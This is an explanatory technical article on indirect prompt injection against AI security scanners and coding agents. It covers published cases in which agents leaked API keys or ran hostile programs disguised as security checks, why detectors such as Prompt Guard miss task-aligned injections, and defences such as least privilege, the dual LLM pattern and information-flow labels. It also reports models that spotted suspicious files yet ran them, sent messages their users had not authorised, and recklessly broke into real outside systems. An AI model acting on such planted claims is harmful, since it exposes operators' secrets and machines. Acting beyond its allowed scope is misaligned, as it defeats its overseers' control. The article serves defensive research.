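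Of the published cases, another test comes closest to the reasoning behind a disguised leak. The page again announced a vulnerability, but this time the agent had to submit the contents of its own environment variables to exploit it. The agent sent them to the server, including an API key. As in the kettle shop, an outsider made an unverified claim about a weakness, and the agent used a real secret to test it.

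The attacker owned the site under test, so they didn't need a public comment. A rule allowing requests only to the target would not have stopped this attack. A company scanning its own website is less exposed, since an attacker normally has to break in to control the server's responses. Independent testers face the problem more often because they regularly test other people's machines.

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning tried 14 variants of the attack ten times each, and 128 of the 140 attempts (91%) succeeded. The most successful category worked every time, and the least successful, which hid the instructions in comments or documentation, worked in 7 attempts out of 10. The average attack took about 20 seconds. Most variants aimed to run a command on the tester's machine, so 91% isn't the success rate for stealing a key. The researchers call the agents in this test unprotected, but they say CAI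 already had some guardrails, including labels that marked server responses as data.

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning then added four layers of protection. CAI could run its commands in a disposable container, check web responses for signs of injection, refuse to write suspicious scripts, and screen the agent's inputs and outputs. After that, none of 140 attempts succeeded. However, these attempts used the same 14 variants as the first round, and at least one of the new filters looks for wording that appears in them, whereas an attacker would use different wording. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning acknowledge that the defence is fragile and that any new model capability or design change could create a way around it.

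### Malware in place of a security checker

A filter of that kind would find little in an attack that the AI Now Institute published in July 2026. The institute is a research organisation that opposes using AI agents that can run programs on untrusted code. In the experiment, which it calls Friendly Fire, a user asks a coding agent to test the security of a software library. The library's documentation recommends a bundled security checker. The agent runs the checker as part of its review, and the checker launches a hostile program.

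AI Now tested Anthropic's Claude Code with three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Both products ran in modes where a second model approves routine actions instead of the user. The library was a modified copy of geopy, which programmers use to look up geographic coordinates. The researchers knew that Claude Code often inspects a program before running it, so they added decoy material to make the hostile program look legitimate. They designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other three models without changes.

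The researchers also asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether they saw any prompt injection in the library, and neither identified any. AI Now cautions that the answer can vary with the model, the context and the wording of the question. Still, the result isn't surprising, because many legitimate projects recommend a checker in their documentation, and the sentence recommending this one was dangerous only because of what the checker did.

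An overt instruction unrelated to the agent's task may be easier to catch. AI Now mentions a real case from May 2026 in which the maintainer of jqwik, a tool for testing Java programs, planted an instruction for AI agents to delete users' tests and code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but some other agents didn't. The two attacks differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but the contrast fits the idea that task-aligned injections are harder to recognise.

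Sonnet 5 sometimes recognised that the added files weren't part of the original library, and Opus 4.8 sometimes recognised that the program didn't match the source code supposedly used to build it, but they ran the program anyway. Either discovery would have been a good reason for a human reviewer to stop. A scanner that can spot a discrepancy therefore also needs a rule for what to do next, and that rule can't depend on the model's opinion of how serious the discrepancy is.

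AI Now doesn't explain why Claude Code's approval model, which isn't shown what the agent has read, allowed the program to run. One likely reason is that the user had asked for security testing, and running a project's security checker seems to fit that request. Withholding the documentation from the approval model gives little protection if an attacker can make the action match what the user asked for.

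AI Now says it repeated the attack "numerous times, with success" but gives no success rate. Adversa AI, a security company, lists later experiments on the same approval mode. In one, the mode allowed the attack in 60% to 80% of runs, and the report ended without a fix. In another, the agent improvised a wrapper to contain code it was examining, but the wrapper provided no real protection and the code ran.

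Friendly Fire is good evidence that an attacker can disguise a harmful step as part of a security review. The researchers aimed to run code on the user's machine and stopped once they had done so, so they never tried to get the agent to disclose a secret. Running code is in some ways worse than a leak, because a hostile program can look for secrets and send them out itself, and a check on the agent's comments and reports would miss them. The attack fell outside Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosure policies, but AI Now told both companies about it.

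### The cases compared

| Agent or experiment | What the agent read | What made the request plausible | Where the data or action went | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code Security Review | A pull request title | Little beyond the label "security finding" | A comment and the build log | Anthropic blocked one program and warned against untrusted pull requests |
| Gemini CLI Action | An issue and its comments | Forged permission to share keys | A public comment | Google added instructions to the prompt |
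| GitHub Copilot Agent | Hidden text in an issue | A debugging task assigned by a maintainer | A file in a pull request | GitHub said it was exploring restrictions |
| Claude Code GitHub Action (Microsoft's test) | Text of the kind found in issues and comments | A supposed compliance review | A comment, the build log or an outside server, depending on the workflow | Anthropic blocked access to several system files |
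| CAI | A page from a hostile server | An announced vulnerability and a way to exploit it | The attacker's server, or a command on the tester's machine | The developers added four layers of protection |
| Friendly Fire | A library's documentation | A recommended security checker | A hostile program on the user's machine | AI Now reports no fix |

Claude Code Security Review produced the output that most resembles a disguised leak, and the CAI test involved the most similar reasoning. No published attack on a product in use combines the two, with an agent posting a secret publicly because it believes this confirms a vulnerability. PortSwigger's labs do, but their scanners were made for training.

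### Use by criminals

No criminal is known to have stolen a secret by getting a security scanner to publish it as proof of a vulnerability. The Next Web says attackers already exploit similar weaknesses, but it doesn't identify any theft through the three agents Guan and colleagues tested.

The closest known crime happened in February 2026 and involved Cline, an AI coding assistant. trackr.live, relying on a report in The Hacker News, says that someone compromised a workflow built on the Claude Code GitHub Action and stole a token for publishing to npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. A malicious version of Cline containing an unauthorised agent was then available for about eight hours. The account doesn't mention a security review or a false finding.

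Microsoft has also seen strangers attempt prompt injection against AI workflows in public repositories. In one case, on a copy of a large documentation project, someone posted an issue disguised as a request for diagnostic features. The project's AI bot found the right file, added hidden code and opened a pull request. If a maintainer had accepted the change, the code would have stolen the login sessions of visitors to the documentation site. Microsoft believes the person was using the copy to find out which attacks work.

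In April 2026, SecurityWeek reported that Google's monitoring had found an increase in malicious prompt injection. The attempts remained unsophisticated, and many were harmless.

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that nobody has used the technique. An attacker who deletes the comment and renames the pull request leaves little for a maintainer to notice, and nobody can tell from a stolen key how it was taken. Criminals may also not have needed such a careful disguise so far, because a plain instruction in a pull request title was enough to make a security reviewer publish its keys.

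## Judging what an injection detector can stop

An injection detector is a filter, classifier or model instruction meant to recognise injected instructions and block or flag them. Guan's pull request title contained an outright order, which a detector could have looked for. The planted review in the kettle shop contained only a claim and a suggested way to check it, and a conscientious customer could have written it.

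Detectors differ in what they look for, and those differences affect whether such a review gets through.

### Four kinds of detector

The simplest detectors check whether a text resembles a known attack. Meta's Prompt Guard and a similar tool, PIGuard, are small language models trained on harmless text and known injections. They take little compute to run and don't need information about the agent's task. The kettle shop's review has little in common with known injections, since it neither tells the model to ignore its instructions nor claims to come from the system. It does use security vocabulary, but a scanner often encounters that in error messages, bug reports and its own test inputs when a site displays them.

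Other detectors check whether a text contains any instructions, on the theory that data shouldn't. DataSentinel gives the text to a model along with an order to repeat a secret word and ignore everything else. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the text has probably diverted it. An attacker may be able to avoid detection by making a claim instead of giving an order. Harmless text also often contains instructions. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grammar checker that tells a writing assistant to simplify complex sentences. A detector that flagged every instruction would also flag the delivery form on a shop's website.

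Some newer detectors compare the instruction with the agent's task. They let the grammar checker's advice through because it helps with the editing the user asked for. If an agent's job were to summarise reviews, such a detector would probably catch the injected review in the kettle shop, since summarising doesn't involve testing how the shop handles keys. But a scanner's job is to confirm weaknesses, and the review suggests a way to confirm one, so the detector may let it through.

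The remaining approach is to check whether the agent's next action serves the task, regardless of what the text says. An attacker can reword a review indefinitely, but the theft still requires the scanner to send the key somewhere. Anthropic's guard model works this way, judging actions without seeing what the agent has read. The weak point is the description of the task. If the operator has asked the scanner to test the shop's forms and confirm whatever it finds, submitting a string to a form is ordinary work. It becomes a leak only because the string is a live key, and this check may not detect that.

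### Emails that differ by one clause

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested how well detectors of known attacks handle text that makes misleading claims. They used a language model to write 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differ in only one clause. In one version, the clause claims authority, for example by citing a policy that already allows the recipient's AI assistant to send confirmations. In the neutral version, the sender might just say that an automated reply is fine. Both versions mention the assistant, so a detector can't use that word to tell them apart, and neither uses phrases typical of injections.

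The researchers ran two versions of Prompt Guard on all the emails and measured how well each separated the authority-claiming emails from the neutral ones. They used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen authority-claiming email a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen neutral one. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and a coin toss has 0.5. Prompt Guard had 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 had 0.59, so the older version tended to give the neutral emails slightly higher scores. Lowering the score that triggers an alarm wouldn't help much, because AUROC already takes every possible threshold into account.

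The test was hard because the researchers had removed the wording that Prompt Guard looks for and given the classifiers only the email, without the user's request. Some emails that claim prior approval are also honest. The result suggests that such a classifier can't tell whether a plausible claim is true, but it doesn't show that Prompt Guard misses ordinary injections. A disguised finding also makes a plausible claim, although none of the test emails was about a security weakness.

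When a user had asked only for a summary of the same emails, Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model, still replied to 54.0% of the authority-claiming ones and 49.8% of the neutral ones. The false claim added only about four percentage points, and most of the errors came from the model misjudging what its user had allowed. SecAlign, a version of the same model with extra training against prompt injection, did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1% of them, respectively.

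Explicit limits reduced unauthorised messages in another experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, which involved no attacker. They gave agents 100 email threads that combined a task the user had authorised with a message to an outsider, one the user had not authorised. GPT-5.2 sent the unauthorised message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. An operator can take the same precaution by telling the scanner that no test may publish a real secret, but GPT-5.2's remaining 12% is a reason not to rely on it.

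### How far the impossibility argument goes

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also give a proof of the trade-off between stopping false justifications and blocking true ones. Imagine two situations in which an agent has exactly the same information. In one, the information is true and a certain action is appropriate. In the other, an attacker has made the information up and the action is harmful. The agent can't tell the situations apart, so it must take the action with the same probability, p, in both. It then carries out the attack with probability p and refuses the legitimate request with probability 1 − p:

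P(attack carried out) + P(legitimate action blocked) = p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of these errors must therefore have a probability of one half or more. Making the agent more cautious lowers the probability of one error and raises that of the other by the same amount.

The proof is sound but depends on such a pair of situations existing. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say in their appendix that the proof doesn't establish that every deployment has such a pair, and that a trusted way to verify the information can remove the ambiguity. They expect the problem to become more common as agents become more autonomous.

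A scanner does encounter harmless and malicious inputs that look alike. For example, a comment might mention that an old administration page is still online. The commenter could be a helpful user or someone luring the scanner to a page they have prepared, and it may be impossible to tell which from the comment alone. A detector that blocks every such lead will make the scanner worse at finding weaknesses.

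Publishing a live key is different because a legitimate test hardly ever requires it, so the operator can set p to zero and lose almost nothing. The argument therefore limits a rule about what the scanner may publish much less than it limits a detector, which has to distinguish honest strangers from dishonest ones. Enforcing the rule still requires recognising a key, but a program can often do that by comparing the outgoing data with a list of the operator's secrets.

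### Detectors that know the task

Three defences from 2026 take the task into account, and all three have much better results than Prompt Guard.

AlignSentinel uses attention, the numbers inside a language model that indicate how strongly it connects each token with each other token. A small classifier examines the attention between a tool's output and the user's request, then sorts the output into one of three groups: text with an instruction that conflicts with the task, text with an instruction that fits it, and text with no instruction. Jia and colleagues trained and tested it on different simulated agents from the same eight areas, including coding, shopping and the web. In the main test of injections in tool output, AlignSentinel missed at most 1% of injections in any area and wrongly flagged at most 1% of the harmless outputs. Prompt Guard 2 missed between 70% and 100% of the injections.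 AlignSentinel also did well when trained on four of the areas and tested on the other four.

However, every hostile instruction in this benchmark directs the agent away from its task, and Jia and colleagues define any instruction that fits the task as harmless. A disguised finding is hostile but fits the task. If AlignSentinel classified one as fitting the task, the classification would be correct under those definitions, and the attack would still get through.

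*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses attention to find the passages that most influenced an agent's action. A second model then receives those passages, the task and the action, and applies a list of written rules to decide whether the passages contain an injection. On AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which agents handle email, banking, travel and workplace chat, the system reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 22% to 1% or less. The share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell only from 73% to 71%.

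The rules conflict on whether a disguised finding counts as an injection. One treats any request for the model to reveal secrets as an injection. Another exempts instructions that are necessary for the task, and a third exempts content from a source named in the task. In the researchers' example, a user asks the agent to read an email from Alice, so instructions in Alice's email don't count as an injection. An operator who asks a scanner to test a shop has arguably named the whole shop as the source, including its reviews.

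Operators could edit the rules to remove that exemption for a scanner, but they would probably get more false alarms. Even with the exemptions, AgentWatcher raised a false alarm when an agent shopping for pencils came across an email from Alice asking for a light bulb. However, Wang and colleagues trained the second model partly on generated attacks that steal keys under a pretext, such as including them in a debugging log. That training may help it recognise a similar theft in a scanner.

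The third defence, RETA, trains the agent to check its own actions. Before each tool call, the agent considers whether the text it has just read contains an attempt to redirect it and whether the planned call follows from the user's task alone. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated the training attacks with another model. They rewarded that model for finding new strategies as well as for succeeding, to keep the agent from learning to resist only a few familiar tricks.

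RETA's results are impressive because the attackers in the main test could revise their text after seeing how the agent responded. With the defence in place, six such attack methods, each tried on 40 cases, succeeded 7 times out of 240 (2.92%) against one small model and 9 times (3.75%) against another. Without it, the rates were 32.1% and 14.2%. In all 40 cases, the undefended model was already vulnerable.

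Here too, the attacker's task differs from the user's by definition. An agent asked to read a bill can work out that sending money to a stranger isn't part of the job. A scanner told to "confirm weaknesses in this shop" has no such clear reason to refuse to post a string in the shop's review form. If the scanner took only actions that followed from the operator's words alone, it couldn't pursue legitimate leads it found on the site.

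He and colleagues also examined RETA's failures. Sometimes the agent recognised that a request was untrustworthy and carried it out anyway, much as the models in Friendly Fire noticed suspicious files and still ran the program. In other cases it refused to use information the user's task required.

None of these three evaluations includes a harmful request that fits a scanner's job, which is the case that matters most here. The defences might still catch such a request, particularly if it openly asks for a secret, but their success rates don't show how often.

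### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Many evaluations use a fixed collection of attacks, which favours the defence because a real attacker can try something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted. Some were programs that generated a text, measured how well it worked, and used the result to write a better one. Others were people in a competition with more than 500 participants. The researchers did not tightly limit computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all.

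Most of the defences had originally reported near-zero attack success rates. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, including three detectors (Prompt Guard, Protect AI's detector and Google's Model Armor). PIGuard did better, but the attacks still succeeded against it 71% of the time.

Some of the winning texts were task-aligned injections. One claimed that company policy required the agent to delete a tracking file whenever it rescheduled a meeting. Another presented the attacker's request as a step the agent had to complete before doing what the user wanted. Nasr and colleagues say that detectors can't flag texts like these without also flagging many more harmless ones. Both injections are similar in structure to a claim that a weakness needs proof before the scanner can report it.

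The automated attackers saw the detector's verdict and confidence score after each attempt, whereas a stranger posting a review on a shop's website sees only what the scanner does in public. But such an attacker can practise on an openly available detector or subscribe to the same commercial scanner. On a selected set of scenarios, at least one human competitor succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

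He and colleagues found a similar gap in their own tests of PIGuard on one model. PIGuard cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 33.3% to 3.33%, but adaptive attacks succeeded 33.8% of the time with it and 32.1% without it. The two tests used different cases, but a buyer who saw only the fixed-attack results would think that PIGuard stopped nine out of ten attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, when it gave no measurable protection against the adaptive ones.

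Attackers can adapt with very little effort. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 write emails to persuade another copy to send a message its user hadn't authorised. The original emails, which claimed authority, had worked less than 1% of the time. With up to 45 attempts per scenario, the attacking model succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, and its first email was enough in 61.4%. Its most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user, which the agent couldn't check.

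### How well current models resist injection

Text that gets past a detector still has to influence the model, and models have become harder to influence. In the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

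Participants beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, or 35%, which is higher than their success rate per attempt. The per-scenario rate is more relevant to someone worried about a persistent attacker than to someone worried about a single careless attempt, for whom the per-attempt rate is more useful. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to cause, so outsiders would probably find the task harder.

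The harmful actions were related to the agent's work. For instance, an agent sorting emails might have to mark an urgent message as read. But each action was clearly against the user's interests, and the researchers did not vary how well the action fit the task, leaving that to future work.

More recent figures come from system cards, the reports on testing that developers publish with their models, and they vary heavily with the setting. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported no successes in 200 attempts at one attack in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface and used extended thinking, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

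Later models did better. Anthropic said Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, but Claude Opus 5 then beat it. The Decoder reports that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 2.6% for Mythos 5, 2.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 as a browser agent, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios.

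TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates when attackers addressed it directly and higher rates when attacks arrived through tools and outside content, as they do with a scanner.

A result of zero is encouraging but doesn't rule out failures. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what browser agents encounter, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% would be consistent with seeing no successes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar warning that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings. The browser-agent figures don't cover a scanner instructed to confirm weaknesses, which is a different setting.

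### Repeated attempts and false alarms

Suppose that a detector stops 95% of attempts and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it stops 20 in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

An attacker has a 64% chance of getting past the detector in 20 attempts and a slightly better than even chance in 14.

Real attempts aren't fully independent. A classifier normally gives the same verdict each time it reads the same review, so the attacker needs new wording, not just another scan. If every attempt against Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have succeeded about 98% of the time within 20 attempts, but they had reached only 78.6% by the 200th. This is presumably because some scenarios were much harder than others. However, an attacker who learns from each failure may do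 better than the calculation suggests.

The calculation also assumes that nobody responds to the alarms. The first attempt has a 95% chance of setting one off. If the operator stops the scan at the first alarm and removes the account that posted the text, the attacker's chance of getting past the detector falls from 64% to 5%. The detector is therefore far more useful to an operator who can act on every alarm.

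False alarms can make that impractical. Suppose a scanner reads a million items, such as reviews and pages, and 1 in 10,000 is hostile. The detector catches 90% of the hostile items and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Hostile items | Harmless items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 |

The operator gets about 111 false alarms for each true one. Fewer than 1% of the alarms point to an attack, so the operator would not stop a scan for each one. Even a detector that caught every hostile item would still raise about 100 false alarms for each true one. The operator needs either a much lower false alarm rate or a smaller set of more suspicious items to check.

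One way to get a smaller set is to run the detector only when the scanner is about to do something risky, such as posting text where outsiders can read it. If hostile text were behind 1 in 100 of those actions, the same detector would give only 1.1 false alarms for each true alarm. Wang and colleagues also recommend checking only risky actions, but mainly to save time. AgentWatcher takes about 8.2 seconds per check, so checking 10,000 requests one after another would take almost 23 hours.

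The rate of false alarms also varies with the material. In tests by Wang and colleagues, adding PIGuard barely affected an agent's work on AgentDojo when there was no attack. On a benchmark of web tasks, it cut the share of tasks the agent handled correctly from 99% to 8%. A company considering a detector should therefore try it first on its own pages, including bug reports and support forums, where harmless text is most likely to look like an attack.

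### What a detector is worth

Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks, which were most of what Google's monitoring found.

An injection detector may also reveal an attempt to manipulate the scanner even if the attempt would have failed. A filter on outgoing data would miss such an attempt because it raises an alarm only when a secret is about to leave. Once warned, the operator can look for other posts by the same author and check whether earlier scans leaked anything.

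In PortSwigger's defended lab, the warning went only to the scanner's own model. It should also go to a person or program that can stop the scan.

When a vendor advertises an attack success rate, the buyer should ask whether it is measured per attempt or per scenario, and whether the attackers could adapt to the defence. The buyer should also ask for results on harmful requests that fit a scanner's job. Without those results, the buyer can learn little about disguised findings, even from a rate near zero.

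An operator shouldn't give a scanner more access because its detector performs well, since injected text is most likely to get through when it closely resembles the scanner's own work. The other controls have to work even if the detector misses such text.

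## Limiting what the scanner can read and do

The kettle shop could have prevented the leak without recognising the planted review as an attack, either by blocking the scanner's access to the delivery key or by stopping the scanner from submitting reviews.

PortSwigger advises operators to assume that an attacker can steer the scanner's model, and gives four principles for limiting the damage. Operators should give the scanner only the permissions that the current test requires, and keep its accounts separate from those of real administrators. The application or its API should enforce the access rules, because the model might follow a malicious instruction. Operators should also treat everything users can edit as untrusted, including profile fields and comments stored in a database.

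Applying these principles involves several decisions, and each restriction leaves some part of the site less thoroughly tested.

### Accounts

A dedicated test account keeps the scanner's permissions and log entries separate from any employee's. Lending the scanner an employee's login is the quickest way to set up a scan, but it gives the scanner every permission the employee has collected over the years, and nobody reading the logs can tell whether the employee or the scanner made a particular change.

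The kettle shop needs two customer accounts with invented names and addresses to test whether one customer can read another's orders. The test doesn't need a support login, which the operator can save for a separate scan of the support pages. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends that an agent's permissions never exceed those of its user, and that developers reduce them further where possible.

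The accounts' passwords and session tokens should expire soon after the scan ends, so a thief has little time to use them. Expiry doesn't protect other secrets the scanner comes across, such as the delivery key, which might stay valid for years.

A scanner using a new test account will miss flaws on pages that appear only for customers with a history, such as refunds and disputed payments, unless someone adds made-up history to the account. A log full of refused requests, or a report that omits whole sections of the site, suggests that the account has too little access or too little data. If the scanner opened pages that no planned test required, it probably has too much access.

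### Secrets within reach

Even an account with sensible permissions can expose secrets, because pages often display more than their users need. Support staff who book deliveries don't need to see the key that the shop's software uses to book them. The shop could display only its last four characters, which would also protect the key from a careless employee. A test copy of the site could use a key that works only with the delivery company's test service, if there is one.

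The scanner may also find secrets in source code, configuration files or the environment variables of its own process. Keeping a key out of the scanner's reach is safer than blocking particular ways of reading it, as Anthropic did in its GitHub tools. The scanner can send its language model requests through a small separate program that holds the key and adds it before forwarding them to the model's provider. An attacker who controls the scanner could still run up a bill through that program, but couldn't publish the key.

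A scanner that never encounters real secrets can't discover one that a developer has left in a public file by mistake. Conventional secret-scanning programs can do that job, since they search for known formats and don't follow instructions in the text. After a trial run, the operator should search the scanner's logs and reports for real keys and real customers' names. Any match means that the scanner can read something it shouldn't. (A canary allows a similar check without a real secret.)

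### Requests

The leak would also have failed if the scanner could only read pages. But then it would miss most cases of stored cross-site scripting, in which a website saves an attacker's code and runs it in other visitors' browsers. Testing for this involves submitting something and seeing how the site displays it.

Deciding form by form what the scanner may submit makes more sense. On the live shop, the operator might let it add kettles to a basket but not post reviews, send messages or place orders, and test those actions on a copy of the site instead. Blocking by type of request isn't reliable enough, since some badly designed sites delete data in response to a request that should only fetch a page.

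The scanner's tools need limits too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of `find`, a standard command that locates files but can also run programs on them, and suggest replacing it with a tool that can only search. Rules about tools can hold up well against attacks that adapt to the defence. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks in *AutoDojo*, and of five defences that had almost completely stopped fixed attacks on one model, only Progent, which restricts tool calls, still worked.

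Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and left the agent to do whatever the content called for. An instruction to "confirm whatever you find" is nearly as open-ended. An instruction to check whether one test customer can open another's orders is easier to turn into a rule, because it names the accounts and pages involved.

Unexpected reviews, purchases or emails from a test account show that the scanner's limits are too loose. If the limits are too tight, the report may show no vulnerabilities in a form that the scanner never submitted, so the report should also list untested forms.

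### Machines

Scanners often run inside a company's network, where they can reach systems closed to outsiders. The operator can instead put the scanner on a separate machine and allow it to connect only to the site under test and the services that site depends on, such as a sign-in provider.

That rule alone won't keep the scanner away from internal systems. Every web request has a Host header naming the site it is for, and a company's front server may use that header to choose which internal system handles the request. PortSwigger describes how an attacker can get a scanner to connect to the permitted site but name an internal system in the header. The firewall allows the connection, and the front server passes the request to the internal system. The front server therefore needs its own list of acceptable names, and another firewall should separate it from systems the shop doesn't use. Redirects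 can cause the same problem, so the program that sends the scanner's requests should check each redirect's address before following it.

The scan will miss weaknesses in any system the operator excludes. If an excluded system's log contains requests from the scan, the exclusion rules have a gap. If the scan never gets past the login page, the rules may be blocking something it needs, such as the sign-in provider.

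Scope needs this kind of enforcement even when nobody is attacking the scanner. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The network restrictions had also failed, so an operator should test the scanner's restrictions before each scan by trying to reach a forbidden address from its machine.

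### Where to enforce the rules

Prompt instructions are the weakest way to enforce any of these limits, because the attacker's text reaches the same model. Rahul Dev T Y and Nath point out that most guardrails were designed for chatbots, on the assumption that the input is trustworthy, the output is only text and a person is supervising. All three assumptions can be wrong for an autonomous scanner.

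The operator can check whether a rule is enforced outside the prompt by manually trying a forbidden request from the scanner's machine with the scanner's credentials. If the request works, the rule exists only in the prompt.

Controls outside the model can check different things. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) finds that enforcement depends on the information available at each checkpoint. A firewall can check the address a request is going to but usually not its encrypted contents. The shop's server can check which account sent a request, but not whether a product review contains a key from somewhere else. A gateway between the scanner and its tools can check the whole request, provided the scanner has no other way to send it.

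Even a gateway may check too little. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) tested one by replaying the tool calls required by the tasks and attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark. The gateway allowed every call needed for 91 of 97 tasks and blocked 523 of 588 attacker goals (88.9%), but it blocked only 65.8% of attacker goals in the travel tasks. One of those attacks asks the agent to post a hotel review. The destination isn't suspicious, and the gateway didn't inspect the content. A key in a kettle review could get through for the same reason.

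PortSwigger advises enforcing access rules on the server, but one purpose of a scan is to find places where those rules fail. If a bug lets any customer open the support pages, the scanner may open them too and read the delivery key. The limits on the scanner's data and network access therefore have to work even when the site's own rules fail.

### Write actions and administrator pages

Some scans require dangerous permissions. A shop may need to know whether a support employee can give themselves administrator rights, or whether the page for deleting accounts checks who is making the request. Testing this means using privileged accounts and sometimes deleting data.

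The best place to run the scanner is a disposable copy of the site. The operator creates an administrator account that exists only on the copy, fills the database with invented customers and orders, and connects the payment and email functions to dummy services. The operator should also replace real reviews with invented ones, because administrators' pages often display what users have written, such as comments awaiting approval. If the scanner deletes every account, the operator can restore the copy and start again.

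A copy can differ from the live site in important ways, such as a missing security setting. Someone has to compare the two configurations and may have to repeat a few tests on the live site. For these tests, the operator can create a dedicated account or order and have the server refuse changes to anything else. The scanner proposes each test, a person approves the exact request, and an ordinary program sends it. This is slow, so it suits a short list of tests. The separation has failed if a real customer receives an email from the copy, or if a test changes any record that wasn't created for testing.

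### Separating reading from acting

The controls so far limit a scanner whose model both reads untrusted text and decides what to do. Developers can also separate those jobs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their designs on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model writes a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, and can't add to the list afterwards. A planted review could not make the scanner open the support page if the plan didn't include that step. But if the plan includes posting a review, an attacker may still influence what the review says.

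The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models and an ordinary program. One model, the planner, can call tools but never receives untrusted text. That text goes to the other model, the reader, which has no tools. When the reader extracts something from a page, the program stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can use that name in a tool call, and the program fills in the value when it runs the tool.

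A planner often needs to learn something about a page before it can choose a test. The developer can let the reader answer only yes or no, or choose from a fixed list such as "order page", "review form" and "login page". An attacker might still make the reader choose wrongly, but this would usually just waste a test. For coding agents, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest converting outside documentation into a rigid description of its functions, with names of at most 30 characters, so that an injection is unlikely to survive. However, a scanner restricted in this way loses much of the page's meaning, and the language model was there to interpret that meaning.

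This arrangement protects the choice of actions better than the data passed to them. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that an attacker can still influence what the reader returns. The planner also can't carry out a task whose steps appear only in the untrusted text.

### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), also protects the data. Its planner turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python, and a special interpreter runs the program. Every value carries a record of where it came from and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). A policy uses those records to allow or deny each tool call.

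FIDES, a system from Microsoft, uses similar labels. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data a set of permitted readers and mark it as trusted or untrusted. When a model or tool combines two pieces, only people allowed to read both may read the result:

readers(result) = readers(A) ∩ readers(B)

If Ann, Ben and Cal may read one document and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cal may read a summary of both. The summary is untrusted if either document is.

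One policy in FIDES permits actions with important consequences only if no untrusted data influenced the choice of action or its inputs. Another permits sending data only if everyone who can read the destination may also read the data:

readers(destination) ⊆ readers(data)

The second rule is a version of the guard that decides based on the data and its destination, without considering the reason. Costa and colleagues say this rule doesn't prevent prompt injection by itself but limits what a successful injection can do.

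FIDES lets the planner read ordinary results directly. It hides a result in a variable only when reading it would make the planner's context less trusted or more confidential, which would restrict what the planner could do next.

### The delivery key in a labelled scan

Suppose that the kettle shop's scanner used labels of this kind, and that the operator had allowed it to submit test reviews.

| What the scanner does | Who may read the data | Trusted? | Result |
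| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opens the support page | Security team | Yes | The program stores the key and gives the planner only a variable name |
| Opens the kettle's reviews | Everyone | No | The program stores the planted review separately |
| Asks the reader which listed test the review suggests | Everyone | No | The reader chooses "check whether reviews display secrets" |
| Tries to post the key as a review | Security team | Yes | The policy blocks the request, because everyone can read reviews |
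| Posts a made-up string | Everyone | Yes | The policy allows it |
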